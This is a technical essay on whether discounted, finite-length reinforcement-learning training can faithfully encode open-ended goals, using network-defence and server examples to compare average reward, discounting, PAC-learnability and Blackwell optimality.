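# Can discounted, finite-length training encode open-ended, long-run goals?

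## Agents, rewards and the meaning of a faithful encoding

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, a program that takes one action after another, by scoring the results of its actions with numbers called rewards. Training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever collects more reward. Many jobs that people would like to give such an agent have no end date, but the agent nearly always practises in runs of limited length, and the usual algorithms give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. It is not obvious that this training can produce an agent that serves an open-ended goal.

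Keeping a server safe and available is an example of an open-ended goal, because an intruder who leaves today can return tomorrow. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that network defence has no state in which the defender has definitively won. Safety and availability also conflict. Wiping a machine and restoring it from a clean copy removes the intruder, but nobody can use the machine in the meantime.

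TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition for automated network defenders, expresses this goal as a numerical reward. The defending team starts each simulated run at zero and can only lose points. In most zones it loses one point when a simulated user's work on their own machine fails, but it loses ten in the operational zone of the currently active military mission. Restoring a machine takes five steps. The attacker always keeps a foothold in one part of the network, so the defending team never wins outright. Each run stops after 500 steps, and the official score is the mean over 100 runs.

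The runs are bounded for a practical reason. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that nobody can train a defender against live intrusions on a production network, and they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the trainer can start over as often as needed. Work on language-model agents for server maintenance also uses bounded runs. In *AOI* (2026), a language model that diagnoses cloud faults was trained by reinforcement learning on 23 separate tasks. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, give an agent 60 minutes to repair a broken application, watch the repaired system for another 180 seconds, and record a pass or a fail. *SREGym* (2026), a similar set of live failures, names a reinforcement-learning training ground as its next step.

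### Markov decision processes, episodes and continuing tasks

The standard model of such a job is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state, and the probabilities $P$ of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function attaches a number to each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the server, a state could record which machines the intruder controls and which services are up. The actions could be to watch, kill a process or restore a machine, and the intruder's habits would be part of $P$.

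A policy is a rule for choosing an action, given the state or the history so far. It may be random, assigning a probability to each action. The history matters when the agent cannot see the true state. A network defender, for example, usually sees only alerts, most of which are noise.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes episodic tasks from continuing ones (Murphy's word is "continual"). In an episodic task, the interaction stops at some point and a new episode begins from a fresh starting state. If the length is fixed and known, the task has a finite horizon. A continuing task can go on forever. Defending a computer network can be set up as either kind of task. When Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the winning entry for the first CAGE challenge, they ran a simulated network of 13 machines for 100 steps,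 then reset the network and both opponents and began again. The 100-step limit came from the training set-up rather than from the network itself.

### Three ways of adding up rewards

An agent that earns a reward at every step needs some way to combine all these rewards into one number, the return. The value of a policy is its expected return. We write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the expectation over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce.

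For an episode of $H$ steps, the obvious choice is to add everything up at full weight, which is how Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define value in the episodic case:

$$V_H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\Big]$$

The CAGE 4 score is a sum of this kind with $H=500$. Events after the last step have no weight at all.

Letting $H$ grow without limit does not give a usable score for a continuing task. If each outage costs one point, a policy with an outage every day and a policy with an outage every year both end up at minus infinity. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace two remedies back to the early years of the field. One is to shrink each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, for every step of delay:

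$$V_\gamma(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

As long as the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite. The other remedy is to divide by time and take the long-run average reward, or gain:

$$g(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

The average gives the daily outage and the yearly outage different scores, as it should. But no finite stretch of time affects the average, so a service that is down for its entire first year and perfect ever after has the same gain as one that never fails.

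For the server, the average is still the closest of the three to what the owner wants, since an outage in the tenth year is as bad as one today. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also measures performance by average reward, although the algorithms it compares maximise a discounted sum. This mismatch is common. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes the discounted objective as "a crutch" for reaching the long-run average that researchers care about, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects that discounting puts short-term gains ahead of long-term performance.

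Some problems do contain a real discount, because money earns interest or machines break. Dewanto and Gallagher give the exact correspondence for breakdowns. If every step has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted total up to the stop equals the discounted sum. Training a server's defender with $\gamma=0.99$ is therefore equivalent to training it on the assumption that each step has a one per cent chance of being the last. If the server doesn't face that risk, the discount is an artefact of the training method.

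### The effective horizon

The weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. This is also the expected lifetime of the server in the plug-pulling story. It is roughly how many steps ahead a consequence can lie and still matter much.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
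| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still carry some weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100, and a 1,000-point penalty for an outage 500 steps away still counts for nearly seven points. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in hours depends on how often the agent acts. At one decision a minute, the three rows of the table correspond to ten minutes, an hour and forty minutes, and a little under seventeen hours, all far shorter than the interval between weekly backups.

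Training often applies both a discount and an episode limit. Bates and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so the effective horizon happened to match the episode length. Neither figure is related to how long a network needs defending. The researchers mostly kept the default settings of a standard software library, which was enough for their comparison of reward functions.

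### Expression

Here, an encoding of a goal means the whole training objective: the reward function, the method of adding up rewards and the episode length. In one sense, an encoding is faithful if the policies that do best under this objective are also best for the intended goal. This is the test of expression, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation and compares only the two sets of best policies.

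*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent that maximises reward. Defining Alice's task is separate from finding a reward function that conveys it to Bob, and sometimes no such function exists. The task need not take the form of a sum of rewards. It might be an omega-regular goal, a condition on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, such as "after every intrusion, the service eventually comes back". The paper sets aside the other use of rewards, which is to guide the agent with intermediate rewards so that it learns faster.

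An encoding can fail this test simply because the episode ends. In the simulation that Foley and Highnam used, the defender loses 0.1 points for each turn that the intruder has administrator access to an ordinary machine, and one point for restoring the machine. Suppose, for simplicity, that the intruder holds one such machine, does not spread, and does not come back once removed. Leaving the intruder there for ten turns then loses as many points as restoring the machine. With nine turns or fewer left in the episode, a policy that can count turns therefore does best by leaving the intruder in place. A network that has to stay safe indefinitely has no last nine turns, so the right policy restores the machine every time. More training does not fix this, since a better optimiser would only find the neglect at the end more reliably.

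The training objective is also what the code computes, which may differ from its documentation. Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator deducts one point for every restore order, including orders it silently discards because the defender is still busy. The published reward tables omit this penalty. It made up 41.4 per cent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers compare new ones against.

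### Learning

Even if an objective ranks the best policy first, an agent may not be able to find that policy. The test of learning is whether an agent can find a near-best policy from a finite amount of experience with a guarantee, usually a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) one.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, define it for objectives in general, including ones that are not sums of rewards. The learner knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. It collects $N$ sampled transitions, and at any point it may either act or reset the world to its starting state. It then outputs a policy $\hat\pi$. Let $V^{\hat\pi}$ be the value of that policy under the objective and $V^*$ the best value that any policy can reach. The objective is PAC-learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function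 $C$ such that, for every tolerance $\epsilon>0$, every failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and every MDP with the given states and actions,

$$\Pr\big(V^{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ V^*-\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\qquad\text{after}\quad N< C\Big(\frac1\epsilon,\frac1\delta,|S|,|A|\Big)\ \text{samples.}$$

Once someone chooses a tolerance (how far from the best is acceptable) and an acceptable risk of failure, they can calculate in advance a number of samples that is enough. The bound $C$ may depend on the tolerance, the risk, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. Many definitions require $C$ to grow no faster than a polynomial. Yang and colleagues require only that it be finite, so their definition separates goals for which some finite number of samples is enough from goals for which no finite number is.

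A plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps has long been known to be PAC-learnable. The CAGE-style objective with the neglected last nine turns is therefore learnable when treated as a finite MDP, but it does not faithfully express the intended goal.

An encoding can also express the goal correctly when no number of samples fixed in advance is always enough to learn the best policy. Suppose the server needs an update at every step and there are two update tools. One is harmless, and the other has a small probability $p$ of permanently destroying the machine each time it runs. The learner does not know which is which. The reward is 1 for every step on which the server is up, and the criterion is the long-run average. Always using the harmless tool gives an average of 1, while always using the faulty one gives 0, however small $p$ is, because it eventually destroys the machine. The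 encoding therefore passes the test of expression, since the best policy is the one that keeps the server running. But the learner can only identify the faulty tool by seeing an accident, which takes on the order of $1/p$ trials, and this exceeds any number of samples fixed in advance if $p$ is small enough.

### Carrying over

Even if the objective ranks the right policies first and the learner finds a near-best one, the trained agent may go wrong when it runs for longer than it did in training. The test of carrying over is whether the agent keeps pursuing the goal beyond that length. This test applies to the actual trained agent, including any habits it learned in training.

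Two policies that act identically for 100 steps and differently afterwards earn the same return in 100-step episodes, so the training signal doesn't favour either. Suppose restoring is free in the server task, so that "restore whenever there is an intruder" is the best policy for any length of run, and the agent has learned to do this within its episodes. The objective then expresses the long-run goal, and the agent has learned the right behaviour for the steps it was trained on. But if one of its inputs is a step counter that never went above 100 in training, then at step 5,000 that input is far outside the training range, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its network happens to generalise.

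An agent's behavior can also carry over past the end of training when the encoding fails the test of expression. This can happen in the case where the last nine turns reward neglect, if the agent has no clock. An agent that cannot tell turn 95 from turn 5 has to use one rule throughout. If intruders mostly arrive early, restoring is the better rule, and the agent will keep applying it at turn 101 and after.

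A different comparison by Foley and Highnam shows how much worse a trained defender can perform outside its training conditions. A defender trained against one scripted attacker averaged -10.80 points against that attacker and -61.05 against another. This comparison changed the opponent, not the episode length. The challenge scored entries at 30, 50 and 100 steps, all no longer than Foley and Highnam's training episodes.

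Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *SRE-Marathon* that most tests of language-model agents start from a clean system, inject one fault and stop when the agent submits an answer. Their own test keeps a live application running for about 90 minutes while some sixty faults arrive and overlap, and it wakes the agent every two minutes with its earlier notes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, whereas leading agents repaired up to 78.5 per cent of the separate incidents in *SREGym*. The agents, faults and scoring all differ between the two tests, so the gap does not establish that skill on short tasks fails to carry over to long ones. A controlled test would train an agent at one task length and then run it on the same kind of work at several greater lengths.

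### Exact and approximate faithfulness

Each test has a strict and a lenient version. Expression is exact when every policy that is optimal under the training objective is also optimal for the goal. It is approximate when near-optimal policies under the training objective are also near-optimal for the goal. PAC-learnability is approximate by definition, with $\epsilon$ as the measure of closeness. An agent carries over approximately if its performance per step declines only slightly on long runs.

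Abel and colleagues use a more demanding exact standard, and one of their examples shows how a more lenient standard can be met when the exact one can't. An agent has two states and chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in each. Alice accepts any policy except the one that picks $a_2$ both times. For example, $a_2$ could mean postponing a security patch, which is tolerable on one machine but not on both. The exact standard requires all three acceptable policies to tie for best and the fourth to be worse. No reward function on states and actions can do this, because if postponing carries no penalty in either state alone, it carries none in both. The lenient standard only requires the acceptable policies to lie within some margin of the best and above every unacceptable one, so a small penalty for each postponement is enough. If Alice doesn't mind which acceptable policy she gets, she only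 needs a reward that makes "never postpone" the single best policy, which is already exact in the sense of the previous paragraph.

Even when an encoding ranks policies correctly, a learner that only approximates the best policy may choose a bad one. Suppose the two update tools are scored with a discounted sum, $\gamma=0.99$, and the faulty tool destroys the server once in a million uses. The harmless tool has a value of $1/(1-0.99)=100$, and the faulty one has a value of $1/(1-0.99\times 0.999999)$, or about 99.99. The ranking is right, so the encoding is exact. But a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return the faulty tool, which is certain to destroy the server eventually. A tighter tolerance would rule it out, but how tight depends on the accident rate, which nobody knows beforehand. Raising the discount factor also helps, and a policy that stays best for every discount factor close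 enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. In this example, the faulty tool's value falls to half that of the harmless one only when $\gamma$ reaches 0.999999, an effective horizon of a million steps.

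## How the discount factor changes which behaviour is best

Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, even if the world and the rewards stay the same. The simplest case is a choice between a steady income now and a larger one later.

### A payoff that comes too late

Suppose a server's present set-up earns 1 point per step forever (option A). The agent can instead migrate to a better set-up (option B), which means $k$ steps offline at 0 points and then 2 points per step forever. The discounted values are

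$$V_\gamma(A)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_\gamma(B)=\gamma^k\cdot\frac{2}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without the delay, B would be worth twice as much as A. A delay of $k$ steps multiplies B's value by $\gamma^k$, so B is better only if $\gamma^k>1/2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^{68}\approx0.505$ and $\gamma^{69}\approx0.4998$, so the best policy accepts a migration of up to 68 steps and refuses any longer one. At one decision a minute, it turns down a permanent doubling of output to avoid a 69-minute outage.

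The long-run average reward is 2 for B and 1 for A, however long the migration takes. With a 69-step migration, B's undiscounted total catches up with A's at step 138, and its lead then grows without limit. But the best policy for $\gamma=0.99$ never migrates, because the comparison between staying and migrating is the same at every later step.

Raising the reward for B helps surprisingly little, because the longest acceptable delay grows only with the logarithm of the payoff:

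| Discount factor | Longest delay accepted if B pays 2 | If B pays 10 | If B pays 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 21 steps | 65 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 229 steps | 687 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 2,301 steps | 6,904 steps |

Raising the discount factor works better. For any given delay $k$, B is the better behaviour once $\gamma$ exceeds $2^{-1/k}$, but choosing $\gamma$ this way requires knowing $k$.

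A higher discount factor is not always an improvement, though. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which the preferred choice changes twice as the discount factor rises. Going left gives an immediate reward of 10. Going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The undiscounted total favours left, by 10 to 0. The discounted value of going right is $50\gamma-50\gamma^2$, which is more than 10 when $\gamma$ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. In that range, the 50 keeps enough of its value, and the later loss is discounted enough, to make going right look better. An agent therefore chooses correctly at $\gamma=0.2$, wrongly at 0.5 and correctly again at 0.8.

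### When the goal is a plain total

Some long tasks eventually end, and their owner wants the largest undiscounted total reward. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit on how much of that total an agent can lose by training on discounted rewards.

Their result concerns algorithms that estimate the discounted value of each action in each state. If the estimates are right, each one equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate one step later. The mean squared violation of this rule is the Bellman loss $\mathcal L$, which training tries to reduce. Let $L$ be the maximum length of a run and $M$ the largest size an estimate can have. Let $\xi$ measure how poorly the training data cover the situations that other policies would reach. The average shortfall in total reward is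 then at most

$$2L\sqrt{\xi\mathcal L}\;+\;2L\sqrt{\xi(1-\gamma)M}\;\mathcal L^{1/4}\;+\;2L\sqrt{\xi}\,(1-\gamma)M.$$

Perfect training brings $\mathcal L$ to zero and removes the first two terms. The last term remains because it comes from the choice of objective. It contains the product $L(1-\gamma)$, the length of the run divided by the effective horizon. For runs of 1,000 steps, this product is 10 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 1 at $\gamma=0.999$. The formula is only an upper bound, so a large value doesn't prove that the agent loses anything. If runs can go on forever, the bound is infinite and therefore uninformative.

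For endless runs, Yin and colleagues use an example in which an agent can cycle between two states. In the first state, it can wait or move to the second, and either costs 1 point. In the second, it can leave for good at a cost of 1, or return to the first state and collect $\gamma$ points. Without discounting, the quickest exit from the first state costs 2 points in total, while cycling forever loses $1-\gamma$ points per lap, so its total is minus infinity. Discounting reverses the ranking, because cycling is then worth $-1$ and leaving is worth $-1-\gamma$. This holds for every $\gamma$ below 1, so raising the discount factor never makes the two rankings agree.

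However, the reward for going back is $\gamma$, so the problem changes whenever the discount factor does. If we fix that reward at 0.99, leaving becomes the better policy once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9967. The example therefore shows that no single discount factor is high enough for every problem, but not that there is a fixed problem in which every discount factor fails.

In some tasks, discounting does not change which policy is best. Yin and colleagues prove that the discounted and undiscounted totals rank policies identically if actions have certain outcomes and every step gives the same positive reward until the run ends, with no reward afterwards. Both totals are highest for the policy that keeps the run going longest.

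### Discount factors in training

We can't judge from small examples how much the mismatch matters for a trained agent. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) presents three tasks in which a simulated robot drives between marked zones for up to 2,000 steps. In PointTSP, named after the travelling salesman problem, the robot has to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. TimedTSP adds a deadline for each zone, and missing one ends the run. In ColourMatch, driving into a zone changes its colour, and the robot has to make six zones match. All three tasks give small rewards for progress and a bonus for finishing early, and the goal is to maximise the undiscounted sum of these rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of only 0.00004.

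The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Although $\gamma=1$ matches the stated goal exactly, the lower discount factors gave better final scores on all three tasks, especially TimedTSP. One reason is that undiscounted returns are noisier. When the researchers ran the same half-trained policy 20 times from the same starting point, the variance of the undiscounted sum rose steeply with run length, while the variance at $\gamma=0.99$ stayed fairly low. They then changed PPO to estimate the uncertainty of each return and make more cautious updates where it was high. With this change, undiscounted training did about as well as discounted PPO on two tasks and better on TimedTSP.

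The TimedTSP scores, each averaged over 500 runs, show the mismatch. The third agent in the table has two levels, one that picks the next zone and one that drives there.

| Agent | Score discounted at 0.99 | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained at 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO trained at 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level agent trained at 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

PPO ranked first on the measure it was trained on but last on the one the researchers cared about. On one difficult map, where two zones were about to expire, every run of the modified PPO trained without discounting went to them immediately. Most runs of the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 neglected them and soon failed. Discounting is only one of PPO's weaknesses here, though. The two-level agent benefits from a hand-made division of the problem into zones, and on ColourMatch it beat PPO on both measures.

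In these tasks, lowering the discount factor made training steadier but also changed the best policy. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) compared lowering the discount factor with a method that changes training but not the best policy. Their WindyCliff task is a grid of 300 by 150 cells. The start and the goal are 20 columns apart on the bottom row, with a cliff between them. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 and returns to the start if it falls, and earns nothing for any other step. After each action, wind pushes the agent three cells towards the cliff with probability 0.005.

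The researchers calculated the best routes exactly. Lower discount factors gave longer routes, further from the cliff, because the danger is near and the prize is far away. At $\gamma=0.5$, the prize is worth about 0.00001 points at the start, while one step within reach of the cliff carries an expected loss of 0.5. At $\gamma=0.99$, the prize keeps most of its value, and the agents learned a route of 28 steps. Since ordinary steps carry no penalty, discounting is the only reason to hurry. Without discounting, the best route would be the one with the fewest falls, however long it took.

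The alternative was to return the agent to the start at random moments during training. The algorithm kept what it had already learned and learned nothing from the jump itself, so resetting changed the experience the agent gathered but not which policy was best. Moderate reset rates made learning faster, whereas agents learned at roughly the same speed across ten discount factors from 0.3 to 0.99. Because these agents stored a separate value for every state and action, the experiment can't show whether discounting makes a neural network's learning more stable.

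Samiei and colleagues also stored values in a table and found that the discount factor mattered a good deal. Their agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items on a 25-by-25 grid, but the best effective horizons were only 16 and 32 steps. When they scattered the items more widely in a related test, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps. For a task with a single large prize that disappears after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was about 128 steps. The best setting followed the spacing of the rewards much more closely than the length of the task. The table recorded the agent's position and direction but not which items were left, which may have made long-range estimates less useful.

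### Whether discounting defines a best policy at all

These comparisons assume that there is a best policy for each discount factor. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that there usually isn't one in large continuing tasks.

Under the usual definition, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if, from every state $s$, its discounted value $v_\pi^\gamma(s)$ is at least as high as any other policy's. This definition doesn't rank all policies, because one policy may be better in some states and worse in others. That is harmless in a small problem where the agent can store a separate choice for every state, because there is always a policy that is best in all of them.

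A large problem has too many states for that. The agent has to use function approximation, which means a neural network or another formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters that treats many states alike. Such a formula usually can't represent the policy that is best in every state, so the agent needs the best policy among those it can represent. Suppose one such policy has values of 10 and 4 in two states and another has values of 6 and 9. Each is better in one state, so the definition doesn't rank them. To compare them, we need one number for each policy, and the natural candidate is a weighted average of its values, $\sum_s\mu(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s)$, where the weight $\mu(s)$ is how much state $s$ matters.

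In a task that never ends, it makes sense to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run, $d_\pi(s)$. Under mild conditions, these shares do not depend on where the agent started. But with these weights the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. The value of a state is the expected reward there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state:

$$v_\pi^\gamma(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,v_\pi^\gamma(s').$$

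Now average both sides over states, using the weights $d_\pi$. The average of $r_\pi(s)$ is the gain $g(\pi)$. If the present state follows the long-run distribution, so does the next one, and both have the same average value. Call it $J$. Then $J=g(\pi)+\gamma J$, and so

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s)=\frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every policy, so this objective ranks policies by average reward at every discount factor, even $\gamma=0$. In the migration example at $\gamma=0.99$, B scores 200 and A scores 100 however long the migration takes, because the offline steps are a vanishing share of B's time.

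The discount factor is irrelevant to the weighted average above, but ordinary discounted algorithms maximise neither that average nor average reward. Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action in the current state and picks the action with the highest estimate. The 69-step migration lost in this comparison. Naik and colleagues give another example, a choice between 1 point immediately and 2 points after five steps, in which the preferred action depends on $\gamma$.

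The obvious reply is to fix the starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states, and score each policy by its discounted value from there, as the formula for $V_\gamma(\pi)$ given earlier does. Every policy then gets one number, so even the policies that a small network can represent have a well-defined ranking. This version of discounted reinforcement learning is therefore an optimisation problem, despite the paper's title. Naik and colleagues consider it but reject it because it puts too much weight on the beginning of the agent's life, including states that the agent may never see again.

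At $\gamma=0.99$, the first 500 steps carry 99.3 per cent of the total discount weight. For a server that makes one decision a minute, those steps cover the first eight hours and twenty minutes of a service meant to run for years.

With a limited network, discounting can lead to poor long-run results even when no early reward has to be given up for a later one. Suppose a defender spends its first 100 steps on set-up and the rest on routine work, but its network is too small to tell the two apart, so it must follow one rule throughout. The first rule earns 1 point per step during set-up and nothing afterwards. The second earns nothing during set-up and 1 point per step afterwards. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first rule has a discounted value of 63 points at the start and the second has 37. Training therefore favours the first rule, even though its long-run average reward is zero. An agent with a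 network large enough for both rules would use each at the right time, at any discount factor.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. A discounted objective can be well defined in a large continuing task, but it needs a starting distribution, which may have no special importance in the owner's goal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* raises the same objection, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adopts average reward because of the ranking problem. The starting distribution matters less as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but how close $\gamma$ must be to 1 (the Blackwell threshold) depends on the MDP.

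### What the discount factor is for

Some of this disagreement arises because $\gamma$ can be part of the goal or part of the training method. Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount "artificial" when it belongs only to the method. If interest or a real risk of breakdown justifies the discount, refusing the 69-step migration is the right decision. Otherwise, the refusal is a side effect of the training method.

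Discounting is useful as part of the method, partly because it guarantees convergence. With exact calculations on a table of values, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this guarantees that the error halves within 69 rounds, which is also the number of steps that halves the weight of a reward. At 0.999 the error is guaranteed to halve within 693 rounds, and at 1 there is no such guarantee. Discounting also reduces the noise in the estimates, as in the robot tasks.

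A smaller discount factor also keeps the value estimates small. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states that pays 3 points once per lap, an average of 1 point per step. At $\gamma=0.99$ the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Most of each value is the constant $g(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, and only the small differences between values help an agent choose between actions. An error of two per cent in the estimates would be enough to hide those differences. The paper removes the constant by subtracting the average reward from every reward, which leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. With this change, Q-learning on a queueing problem no longer got worse as $\gamma$ approached 1.

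The difficulty is harder to remove on larger tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* tested four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, with 3 million training steps per run. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the final reward per step in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. On a walking humanoid that was reset when it was about to fall, the four algorithms lost between 42 and 75 per cent of their advantage over random actions. On a swimming robot, however, two of the algorithms improved their advantage roughly eightfold. Subtracting the average reward made the typical decline much milder but did not eliminate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) similarly reports that higher discount factors help an agent plan further ahead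 but make its training less stable.

This is why a discount factor that doesn't match the goal can still produce the better agent. Published scores are often undiscounted, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out for Atari games.

The training code may not optimise the discounted objective exactly either. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) describes a common shortcut in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. In theory, the update for an action at step $t$ should carry a weight of $\gamma^t$. On robot tasks with $\gamma=0.99$ and runs of 1,000 steps, this would make the later part of each run almost irrelevant, so most implementations leave the weight out. An action at step 900 then counts as much as one at step 1, but the algorithm still scores each action by the discounted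 rewards that follow it. Training would therefore still favour declining the 69-step migration, whether the option arose at step 1 or step 900.

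## Whether some discount factor is close enough to 1

The 69-step migration loses narrowly at $\gamma=0.99$. It becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds $2^{-1/69}$, about 0.990005, and stays better for all higher values below 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, similarly, every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, also has the highest possible average reward. So in any one finite MDP, some discount factor does bring discounted training into line with the long-run average, but it is hard to know how high that factor has to be.

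### Why the ranking settles

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the proof in a few steps. For any discount factor, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so we only need to compare policies of this kind. A finite MDP has finitely many of them.

In matrix form, the earlier equation for the discounted values of a policy $\pi$ is the linear system $(I-\gamma P_\pi)v=r_\pi$, with one unknown per state. Cramer's rule gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants, both of which are polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every $\gamma$ or at only finitely many points.

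There are finitely many of these crossing points across all pairs of policies and all states, so the largest, $\bar\gamma$, is below 1. Between $\bar\gamma$ and 1, the ranking of any two policies in a given state never changes, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor in that range is optimal at all of them.

The argument fails if there are infinitely many choices. Suppose the agent can pick any positive whole number $k$, wait $k$ steps, and then earn $2-1/k$ points per step forever. The best wait gets longer as the discount factor approaches 1, so no single choice is best for all discount factors near 1.

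Even in a finite MDP, the best policy can change many times as the discount factor $\gamma$ rises toward 1 before it settles. The example from Samiei and colleagues had two changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even number of values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the better of two policies changes at exactly those values. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards $r_0,r_1,r_2,\dots$, so its value is the polynomial $r_0+r_1\gamma+r_2\gamma^2+\dots$, and we can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at the chosen values of $\gamma$.

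The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In another of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent chooses once among three actions, worth $1$, $6\gamma-8\gamma^2$ and $\tfrac83\gamma-\tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$. Only the first is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upwards. But the threshold is 3/4, because the third action is also worth 1 at exactly that discount factor. An algorithm that solves the problem at 0.75 may therefore return the third action, which is not Blackwell optimal.

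### Average, bias and Blackwell optimality

The average reward leaves many ties, and Blackwell optimality breaks them. Suppose policy X keeps a server up from the first step and earns 1 point per step. Policy Y first wastes five steps on pointless set-up, at 0 points, and then does the same. Both have an average of 1. Their discounted values are

$$V_\gamma(X)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_\gamma(Y)=\frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4).$$

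As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference approaches 5, the number of points that Y threw away. In general, the discounted value of a policy from a given state splits into

$$V_\gamma(\pi)=\frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+h(\pi)+e_\gamma(\pi),$$

where $g$ is the gain, $h$ is the bias and the remainder $e_\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The bias is the total reward a policy gathers above or below its long-run average because of where it starts. Here it is 0 for X and −5 for Y. Close to 1 the first term dwarfs the others, so the policy with the higher average wins. If the averages are equal, the bias decides, and a policy with the highest bias among the average-optimal ones is bias optimal.

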